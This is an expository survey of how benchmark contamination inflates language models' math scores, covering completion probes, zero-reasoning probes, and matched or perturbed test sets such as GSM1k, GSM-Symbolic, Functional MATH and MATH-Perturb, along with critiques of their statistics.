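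The method can also miss a large leak. If a model was trained equally on both splits, the subtraction gives roughly zero, just as it does for a model that saw neither. Checking individual problems for exact matches helps only if the developer kept the original format. Aquila2-34B, whose developer had accidentally trained it on the entire GSM8K test set, wrote "The answer is" where GSM8K's files have a row of hash marks, so its output didn't match exactly at those points.

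Even so, models that assign higher probability to GSM8K's text also tend to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to the newly written problems of GSM1k, so predictability is somewhat related to score inflation.

### Completing a problem from its opening

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from other researchers' finding that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH's test set, after reinforcement learning with random rewards. This was strange because reinforcement learning normally improves a model by rewarding right answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained little or nothing from the same training. Either Qwen2.5 was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped, or its earlier training data had included the test problems.

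Wu and colleagues gave the models only the opening of each problem and let them continue. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the real problem, about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different problem, about divisors.

The table shows how often two of the models reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%.

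| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath, from 2022 | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in September 2024, before AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench. It completed more than half of the problems in MATH-500 and none in the two newer sets.

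This is much better evidence about newness than a fall in scores, because reproducing the end of a question takes no mathematics. A hard question isn't necessarily harder to complete than an easy one. The two AIME exams make the best comparison, since they have the same format and should be about equally difficult. The model completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. If the year made no difference, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. A later model, Qwen3-14B-Base, completed 10 and none. (Even a new exam can contain old material, though, and people have found close matches to some AIME 2025 problems on older web pages.)

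A model can complete a test problem it did not see in training if it is given most of the text. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3, although both models came out before the exam. AIME problems often end in stock phrases, so a model can guess a short ending. Completions from 60% or less of the text are more reliable evidence that a problem was in the training data.

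An old benchmark doesn't always leave clear traces in a model's answers. MinervaMath was more than two years old when Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out, but the model completed the text of only one of its 272 problems. Perhaps fewer copies were online, or the problems are longer and so harder to reproduce exactly. AIME problems are harder than most of those in MATH, but their difficulty did not keep them all out of the training data, since the model had memorized some from 2024.

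Wu and colleagues also tested whether memorization explained the gains from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by making the model retrieve memorized answers.

Their explanation is based on the training method, which discourages a token's probability from moving more than 20% from its old value in one update. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops an upward push, and on average random rewards make the token more likely. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already confident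 about, and on MATH-500 it was confident of many right answers.

But a model can be confident because a problem is easy for it, even if the problem wasn't in its training data. Random arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new. The reward experiment is consistent with contamination but doesn't rule out the alternative explanation, although Wu and colleagues say it does. The completion rates are stronger evidence of contamination.

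### Answering without reasoning

A completion test detects contamination only if the model has memorized a problem's wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on MATH problems from Qwen2.5-Math's training data, giving the model the first 40% of each problem and 16 attempts. It reached the right answer 38.6% of the time with the original wording and 19.1% of the time with reworded problems.

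Their alternative is the zero-chain-of-thought probe, which prevents a model from writing out its working, or chain of thought, before its answer. The researchers begin an open model's response with "The final answer is", so that it has to continue with the answer, but they can only tell a closed model to give just the answer. A model that has learned to link a particular question to its answer can still answer it correctly.

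Some models can solve simple problems without written working, so Lan and colleagues compare the result with a clean reference set. One original problem describes a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book, which is 160. The reference version requires the same method but describes a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270 and having memorized 160 doesn't help.

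They tried the probe on two models whose developers had confirmed training on the GSM8K and MATH training splits. As a control they used GSM1k, which came out after both models' training cutoffs. These are the percentages of right answers without reasoning:

| Model | Problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K training | 45.8 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
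| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH training | 53.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM1k | 23.5 | not tested | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM8K training | 29.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | MATH training | 37.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM1k | 16.0 | not tested | 21.5 |

Both models did clearly better on the problems they had trained on than on the reference versions, and most of the advantage remained when the problems were reworded. On GSM1k, neither model had a significant advantage. The GSM1k sample seems to have been smaller (the percentages fit 200 questions, compared with 500 for GSM8K), so a small advantage there would have been harder to detect.

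To summarise such results, Lan and colleagues convert the $p$-value of the gap into a number they call contamination confidence:

$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}, \qquad C = \frac{B}{B+1}$$

This holds for $p$ below about 0.37, and above that $C$ is 0.5. A $p$-value of 0.05 gives $C = 0.71$. They describe $C$ as the probability that the benchmark is contaminated, given even odds beforehand, and also as a measure of how severe the contamination is. Both descriptions overstate what $C$ shows. $B$ is the most that the $p$-value could count in favour of contamination, so $C$ is only an upper limit on that probability. $C$ is also a poor measure of severity because it depends on the number of problems. With a large enough benchmark, a gap of 1 point would bring $C$ close to 1.

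More importantly, Lan and colleagues report in a footnote that when the models could reason normally, their scores on the original problems and the reference set were statistically indistinguishable. They take this as a sign that the two sets are equally hard. If so, the 18-point gap on MATH when Qwen2.5-Math answered without reasoning came with no measurable inflation of its normal score, presumably because it could solve those problems by reasoning anyway.

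The probe may also become harder to use. Lan and colleagues expect that commercial models trained to reason step by step may stop obeying an instruction to answer immediately. If a model's reasoning is hidden, the tester may not notice that it has disobeyed.

### From a trace to a score

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% when it saw the whole problem. This completion test doesn't measure how much memory inflated the model's score, because if the model could have solved all the problems it completed without memory, the inflation from them would be zero. Some of the answers may not have required memory, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 15.0% from the same openings.

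A model can also have memorized a question without being able to answer it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from the first 80%, but it solved only 4 of the 30 when given the full text. It solved 5 of the AIME 2025 problems, so by this count its score didn't fall on the newer exam. However, its average score over 16 attempts at each problem was 18.3% on the 2024 exam and 6.9% on the 2025 exam. Thirty problems are too few to settle how much the exposure helped, and the 2025 exam may have been harder for the model.

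OpenAI found matches in GPT-4's training data for 14 of the 40 questions on the quantitative reasoning section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test. GPT-4 got 71% of those questions right and 88% of the others. Seeing the questions in training presumably didn't make it worse at them. The matched questions may have been harder, or some of the matches may have been false positives. Comparing scores on matched and unmatched questions doesn't isolate the effect of a leak unless the two groups are equally hard.

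Finding no trace is weak evidence that a test is clean. None of these studies checked JEEBench or MathBench (LiveMathBench is a separate benchmark). Even a negative result would depend on which version of a model someone tested. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base could complete 43.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem. After Alibaba trained it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, the figure fell to 7.4%, even though the model had already seen the problems.

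## Grade-school problems rewritten at the same difficulty

Finding a leaked problem in a model's training data doesn't show how much the leak raised the model's score. To measure that, researchers can run a matched replication, in which they write a new test exactly as hard as the old one and give both to the same model. By the earlier formula, the model scores $s + x(1-s)$ on the old test and $s$ on the new one, so the drop equals the inflation.

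Unlike most new benchmarks, a matched replication is meant to be no harder than the original. The comparison depends on a close match, because slightly harder problems will lower scores even without a leak, and slightly easier ones may hide a real leak.

### How Scale AI built GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems built to match GSM8K. It cost their company, Scale AI, about $180,000. They took the idea from a 2019 project by Benjamin Recht and others, which built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks.

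Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the model being tested must work out that he should sell them at $44 each.

The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. That left 1,419, which a quality audit reduced to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about the same size as GSM8K's.

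The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the team also tested whether people could tell the two sets of problems apart. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from groups of five, in which the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

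In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests the new problems were slightly easier, if anything. But this was a small test of speed and could have missed a modest difference in difficulty in either direction.

The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data were older than GSM8K. Each model scored about the same on both tests, but solved very few problems. In early results, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 5.9% on GSM8K and 5.6% on GSM1k. A model that scores 6% can't drop by 8 points, so this check adds little evidence.

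The company released only 50 sample problems to keep GSM1k out of training data, according to Scale Labs. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the rest by June 2025. Once they do, later models can train on GSM1k as they can on any other public benchmark.

### Results by model family

In the revised results, 52 of the 63 models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 points. The last column below, calculated from the two scores, shows how often a model would need to have recalled the answer to a problem it couldn't solve ($x$ in the formula) for recall to explain the whole drop.

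| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Implied $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 12% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 20% |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | 25% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 3% |
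| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | none |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | none |

A small drop in one model means little, because with tests of this size chance could move the gap by about 4 points either way for a model that gets half the problems right, and by about 2 points for one that gets 90% right. Drops across a whole model family are better evidence. All six of Microsoft's Phi models dropped by 1 to 6 points, and every Mistral model except Mistral Large dropped by 1 to 3.5 points. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less consistently, while no GPT, Claude or Gemini model dropped by as much as 1 point.

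Even the models whose scores fell most on the new problems in GSM1k kept most of their GSM8K accuracy. Phi-2's score fell by about 6 points, but it still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

These drops are small compared with the differences between benchmarks. At launch, Claude 3 Opus scored 35 points lower on MATH than on GSM8K, but it scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Allowing for chance, leaked GSM8K answers could account for about 1 of those 35 points. Nearly all of the rest must come from difficulty or from the way the tests were run.

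### Why the largest drop was once 13 points

In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points. The largest was for Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, which scored 74.5% on GSM8K and 61.1% on GSM1k. In the November 2024 revision, its scores were 82.6% and 75.4%, a drop of 7 points.

The main reason was probably a limit on answer length. The testing software's default settings stopped models after 256 tokens, before some had finished their solutions, and the team raised the limit to 1,000. Math-Shepherd gained 8 points on the old problems and 14 on the new ones, so the short limit had apparently lowered its score more on the new ones, perhaps because it wrote longer solutions to unfamiliar problems. The revised GSM1k also had 45 fewer problems, but removing them would have raised Math-Shepherd's score by only about 2 points even if it had failed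 all 45.

The prompt can matter just as much. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt, probably because it didn't write its answers in the expected form, and it did 3 points better on GSM1k. With different worked examples in the prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6 points lower on GSM1k. Claude 3 Opus's 80.2% on GSM8K is also far below the 95.0% that Anthropic reported. Zhang and colleagues saw broadly the same model families drop with both prompts, which is another reason to trust the family patterns more than any single model's result.

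### Did the models that dropped memorize GSM8K?

If memorization caused the drops, the models whose scores dropped most should also be the best at predicting GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a measure much like perplexity, averaged over characters instead of tokens. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops.

The paper's abstract reports this relationship as $r^2 = 0.36$, which would mean a correlation of 0.6, but the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, with a $p$-value of 0.03. The main text is probably right, because a correlation of 0.6 across dozens of models would have a much smaller $p$-value. If so, how well a model predicts GSM8K's text explains only about 13% of the variation in drops ($r^2 \approx 0.13$).

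There were also clear exceptions. Mixtral 8x22B assigned GSM8K's text the lowest probability of any model and its Instruct version assigned it the highest, but their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, predicted the text well, but their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but didn't predict the text especially well. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that scored its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught Math-Shepherd the right solution steps without exposing it to the problems.

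A developer can also inflate a score without any leak of the test problems. Suppose a company trains twenty slightly different versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest on GSM8K. Part of that version's lead will be luck with those problems, and the luck won't carry over to GSM1k. The drop in score on a matched replication includes the effect of anything that helps a model on the old problems but not on equally hard new ones, so contamination is only one possible cause.

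### Why the strongest models showed almost no drop

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strongest models' results. The models' developers may have been more careful to remove test problems from the training data, or the models themselves may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues favour the idea that the models are good enough to solve the new problems, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for its largest model alone. But this argument rests on a small difference. Chance could move Mistral Large's gap by nearly 3 points, and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, which did about as well on the new problems, dropped by only 2.6. OpenAI's own search also found only about 1% of GSM8K's test problems in GPT-4's training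 data, which is some evidence that at least one strong model had clean data.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because a strong model fails few problems that recall could help with, so it can be as exposed to the old problems as a weak model and still show no measurable drop on the new ones. Yi-6B-Chat failed 64% of the new problems, so recalling answers to 12% of the old problems it couldn't otherwise solve would raise its old score by 8 points. GPT-4o failed only 7%, so recall at the same rate would raise its old score by just 0.9 points, too little to detect with tests of this size. Allowing for chance, GPT-4o could have recalled answers to as many as 30% of the old problems it couldn't otherwise solve.

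Accounting for headroom also changes which models look most contaminated. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct's score dropped a third as much as Yi-6B-Chat's, but its implied $x$ is higher, at 17% compared with 12%. Both estimates are rough.

For newer models, the method has less and less to measure, because they have even less headroom on grade-school problems.

### GSM-Symbolic: changing the names and numbers

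In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) found a way to make new problems with less work. The team, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program filled in the blanks, following rules that kept the answers sensible. It produced 50 versions of each question, which gave the team 5,000 problems, or 50 tests of 100 questions each.

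One of the original questions is how many bouncy balls there are among 62 toys if the rest are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. The answer is 14. A new version might have 300 toys, including 60 blocks, 50 stuffed animals and 70 rings, which would make the answer 120.

This is a simple perturbation, an edit that changes the answer but not the solution method. It exposes a model that has memorized the answer 14, but not one that has memorized the steps and can apply them to new numbers. GSM1k can expose both because its problems are not edited versions of GSM8K's.

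Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 of them scored higher on the 100 original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference. The researchers suggest contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesize that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

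GSM-Symbolic also includes versions that are deliberately harder. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and another takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Scores fell as the number of clauses grew. But these questions are both newer and harder than the originals, so the lower scores could reflect contamination of the originals or the added difficulty, and a comparison of GSM8K with MATH has the same problem. Only the versions that change just names or numbers come close to a matched replication.

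### How much of the GSM-Symbolic drop is inflation?

Changing only the numbers can make a question harder. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the template for the toy question can't reproduce the original. The template's totals range from 100 to 500 and its answers from 85 to 200, while the original total was 62 and the original answer was 14.

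The three researchers measured how often two models made addition mistakes as the numbers grew. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in the toy question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. This shows that a model's score can drop even if it hasn't memorized anything, though one template isn't enough to tell how much larger numbers matter across all 100 questions.

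They also respond to Mirzadeh and colleagues' emphasis on how much a model's score varied between sets of 100 questions, even though the reasoning steps stayed the same. A model that gets each question right 74% of the time will usually score between 65% and 83% on a set of 100 by chance. Llama 3 8B's scores were within that range, from about 69% to 81%. This variation would be surprising only if models never made arithmetic mistakes.

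Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent questions, so they used a statistical model that gives each original question its own difficulty, $u$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + \beta_2 \gamma + u$$

Here $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, so a negative $\beta_1$ means the new versions are harder for the model being tested. The term $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, which roughly measures how many digits the model has to handle. It is 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.8 for the version with 300 toys.

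Without $\gamma$ in the equation, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new versions were systematically larger than GSM8K's, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said they stayed close. Once Długosz and colleagues included $\gamma$, the drop was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when it wrote Python code to do the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found was that the models had repeated patterns learned in training.

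A drop that isn't significant may still be real, because GSM-Symbolic's comparison uses only 100 original questions and could easily miss a drop of a few points. But with 20 models, about one would pass the significance test by luck. GSM-Symbolic is therefore weaker evidence of inflation than GSM1k, which has twelve times as many independently written problems and answers about the same size as GSM8K's. Phi-2 dropped by about 6 points on GSM1k too, and larger answers can't explain that drop.

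### Irrelevant statements and a replication in 2026

Scores fell most on GSM-NoOp, a version in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score fell by over 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

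This is weak evidence about contamination, because the questions have new numbers with or without the extra statement. The extra statement tests whether models can ignore irrelevant information, and some of the statements may not have been clearly irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a replication with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replication used 945 new ones, with extra statements written by Claude Opus 4.6. On these questions, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked the extra statements and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. One rejected statement gave last month's sale price for an item, which a reader might reasonably use in the calculation. On the 117 remaining questions, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops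 was statistically significant.

The replication used so few questions that it could have missed a drop of a few points. Its filter may also have favoured the tested models: if GPT-5.5 misreads the same statements they do, it would have removed the questions most likely to mislead them. When Claude Opus 4.6 selected the questions instead, it kept about three times as many and the drops were still not significant, but human judges would be a better check. Even so, GPT-4o was in both studies, and its 32-point drop in the original may have come largely from ambiguous questions.

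## Competition problems altered to change the numbers or the method

Leaks should be easier to detect on competition problems than on GSM8K, because strong models are further from a perfect score on them. Several teams have changed the numbers in these problems, as GSM-Symbolic did for GSM8K, and one team also edited problems so that the original method no longer works.

### Why Functional MATH reported drops of 58% to 80%

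*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, Functional MATH, which turned 2,060 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into short programs that generate new versions. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN aren't next to each other after its letters are shuffled, which is 5/7. The program replaces the word with a random string of 6 to 16 letters that includes two E's. The method stays the same, and the answer for a string of $n$ letters is $(n-2)/n$. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

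The team counted a problem as solved only if a model got the original and all three new versions right. They called the relative drop from the original score the "reasoning gap", and found gaps of 58% to 80%. GPT-4 had the smallest gap, with its score falling from 26.0% to 10.8%.

Srivastava and colleagues treat a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as pure memorization, but their scoring rule produces a gap even for a model that has memorized nothing. Suppose a model has an independent 70% chance of solving each version of a problem. It scores 70% on the originals but solves the original and all three new versions only $0.7^4$, or 24%, of the time. That is 66% lower, so the gap is 66. With one new version instead of three, the gap would still be 30. The rule also gives no credit when a model fails the original but solves a new version, so the gap can never be negative.

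Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, show how much the scoring rule matters when the numbers in AMC and AIME problems are changed. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 91.8% on the original AIME 2024. On the altered problems, it scored 89.0% when results were averaged across versions, but 78.1% when a problem counted as solved only if the model solved every version. The stricter rule therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 points lost.

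Functional MATH had other problems. The models answered without step-by-step prompting, and some new versions were much harder than the originals. One original has two spinners, labelled 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, and asks for the probability that the product of two spins is a two-digit even number. A new version can ask about a ten-digit product. The published program appears to have a bug, because it can describe a spinner with four sections but list more than four labels. GPT-4 solved the original and replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its answer to the original was spurious, but the new questions may have been malformed.

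The gap was larger at MATH's higher difficulty levels, which the paper attributes to more memorization of hard problems. Its scoring rule would produce the same pattern without any memorization, since it penalizes a model most where it is least reliable. A model with a 90% chance of solving each version would have a gap of 27%, compared with 88% for a model with a 50% chance.

### Simple perturbations in MATH-Perturb

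In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary scores instead, so a model could get credit for solving an altered problem even if it had failed the original. They took 279 of MATH's level-5 problems, 164 from the training split and 115 from the test split, and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each. One is a simple perturbation, like those in GSM-Symbolic, and the other is a hard perturbation, a small edit after which the original method no longer works. Both change the answer. A second annotator checked every answer. The models could write out their reasoning but not run code.

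These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | 41.9 | 26.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Most models lost only a few points on the simple versions. If a fifth of the problems switched between right and wrong, chance alone could move a score by about 5 points either way, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues found nothing close to Functional MATH's gaps of 58% to 80%, which they take as a sign that newer models are more robust. That may be partly true, but the two studies also used different scoring rules and prompts.

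Comparing MATH's training and test splits is more informative, because developers can openly train on the training split, so exposure should be higher there. Across all 18 models, the average score on training-split problems fell from 55.9% to 51.7% after a simple perturbation, while the average on test-split problems hardly changed, from 51.2% to 51.1%. The edits therefore don't seem to have made the problems harder in general, and remembered answers to the test problems apparently added little to these models' scores. But all 18 models answered the same 115 test problems, so if the edits happened to make those slightly easier, they could have hidden a few points of inflation.

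MetaMath-13B is an example of heavy exposure, because its developers trained it on rewritten versions of problems from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. After a simple perturbation, its score on training-split problems fell from 32.3% (53 problems) to 7.3% (12), while its score on test-split problems rose from 5.2% (6) to 7.8% (9). Harder numbers can't easily explain the drop, because they should have lowered both scores. By the earlier formula, the model recalled answers to about 27% of the training-split problems that it couldn't otherwise solve, and more than three-quarters of its original score on the training-split problems was inflation.

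Mathstral 7B may have memorized methods, which simple perturbations don't expose. It scored 43.3% on the original problems from the training split and 27.0% on those from the test split, and the gap was almost as large on the simple perturbations (42.1% against 27.8%). The training-split problems weren't obviously easier, since Claude 3 Opus did worse on them than on the test-split ones.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the simple perturbations rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. A model that has memorized a solution from training may get similar help, so the drop after a simple perturbation can understate how much exposure contributed to the original score.

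### Hard perturbations and misapplied methods

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The model must find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people are chosen in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. This still puts all three in consecutive seats, but with the second person chosen in the middle. There are 10 possible middle seats and two ways to place the other two people, so 20 of the $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ outcomes succeed, and the answer is 1/36.

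In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution correctly included the condition that all three people must sit consecutively but left out the condition about their order, giving an answer of 1/12. Huang and colleagues attribute this error to memorization of the original problem. They ran the altered problem 20 times. The model answered correctly in 10 attempts, and they attribute 3 of the 10 errors to memorization. However, someone who had never seen the original could make the same mistake, because the condition about order is easy to overlook.

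o1-mini scored 16 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals. Inflation probably explains little of this, since the simple versions didn't lower its score at all. But the hard versions demand more mathematics. The annotators raised the degrees of polynomials, removed symmetries that had made problems easy, and made numbers so large that checking every case was no longer practical. Huang and colleagues say themselves that this set is more difficult. Without human scores on both versions, there is no independent measure of how much more difficult it is, so the drop can't be divided into extra difficulty and misapplied methods.

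To estimate the second part, they read 20 errors from each of two models, all on hard problems whose original or simple version the model had solved. They judged that memorization caused 40% of the sampled errors from o1-mini and 25% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-mini failed 56 hard problems of this kind in total, so 40% would be about 22 problems, or 8 of the 16 points.

That estimate is very rough. With only 20 errors per model, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude. The classification also depends on what a reader takes to be a sign of memory. In one case, the original problem asks for all integers $n$ that satisfy an equation, while the hard version asks for the smallest $n$ that satisfies

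$$\lfloor n^2/9 \rfloor - \lfloor n/3 \rfloor^2 = 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. o1-mini found 10 and 13, which both work, and gave both instead of just 10. Huang and colleagues count this as memorization of what the original asked for, but it could be ordinary carelessness. A model that had never trained on the originals would provide a useful comparison, because any similar mistakes it made couldn't come from memory of them.

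Other results suggest that o1-mini seldom repeated a memorized answer. Only 9 of its 60 wrong answers on the hard versions matched the answer to the original problem. Its score also fell slightly less on problems from the training split (15 points) than on those from the test split (17 points). If training on particular problems had caused errors, one would expect a larger drop on the training split, unless the model had been trained on both splits equally often.

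Seeing the original problem and solution can hurt a model's performance as well as help it. When the prompt included them, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems it had previously failed, but failed 24 it had previously solved. Some of those answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the original.

*RIDE* (2025) reports an average relative drop in accuracy of 21.7% on a newer set of rewritten competition problems, and even GPT-5 lost some accuracy. The rewriting method deliberately makes problems harder, so these drops again combine the effects of newness and difficulty.

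### Old and new AIME problems with altered wording

If contamination causes the drops, altering older problems should lower scores more than altering newer ones. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested this on 500 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and the 30 problems from 2024. On average, 16 models lost 24.9% of their original score on the older problems and 11.8% on the 2024 ones. The team concludes that the older problems had leaked.

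One set of altered problems kept the original numbers and answers. A language model moved each problem into a new setting. In one, for example, two real numbers $x$ and $y$ became the growth rates of two plant species. Three further versions added noise, such as typos, a random string of characters or the words "true is true". A tested model that recognised a problem could still recall its answer, so the test mainly measures dependence on familiar wording.

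The altered score averages the accuracy on the new setting and the worst result among the three noisy versions. Like Functional MATH's rule, this penalizes inconsistent models. If a model had a 70% chance of solving each version, and the attempts were independent, it would score about 52% on the altered problems, a relative drop of about a quarter. The effect is smaller for real models because they solve some problems every time and others never, but the rule alone could still account for part of both averages.

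The averages also cover different models. Four weak models solved none of the original 2024 problems, so they have no relative drop for that year, and they had some of the largest drops on the older problems. The 12 models in both averages had an average drop of 19.8% on the older problems. One of them, Gemma 2 27B, solved a single original 2024 problem and lost the equivalent of half a problem, which counts as a 50% drop. Without it, the average drop is still larger on the older problems, at 19.1% compared with 8.3% on the 2024 problems.

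For any one model, though, the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points on the older problems and 5 on the 2024 ones, but 5 points on a 30-problem exam is one and a half problems. The team tested each model once, with a setting that makes its answers partly random, and gives no margins of error.

Three undergraduates confirmed that all the altered 2024 problems still had the right answers, but nobody did the same for the 500 older ones. Any faulty rewrites among the older problems would lower scores only on that set, and a leak would have the same effect.

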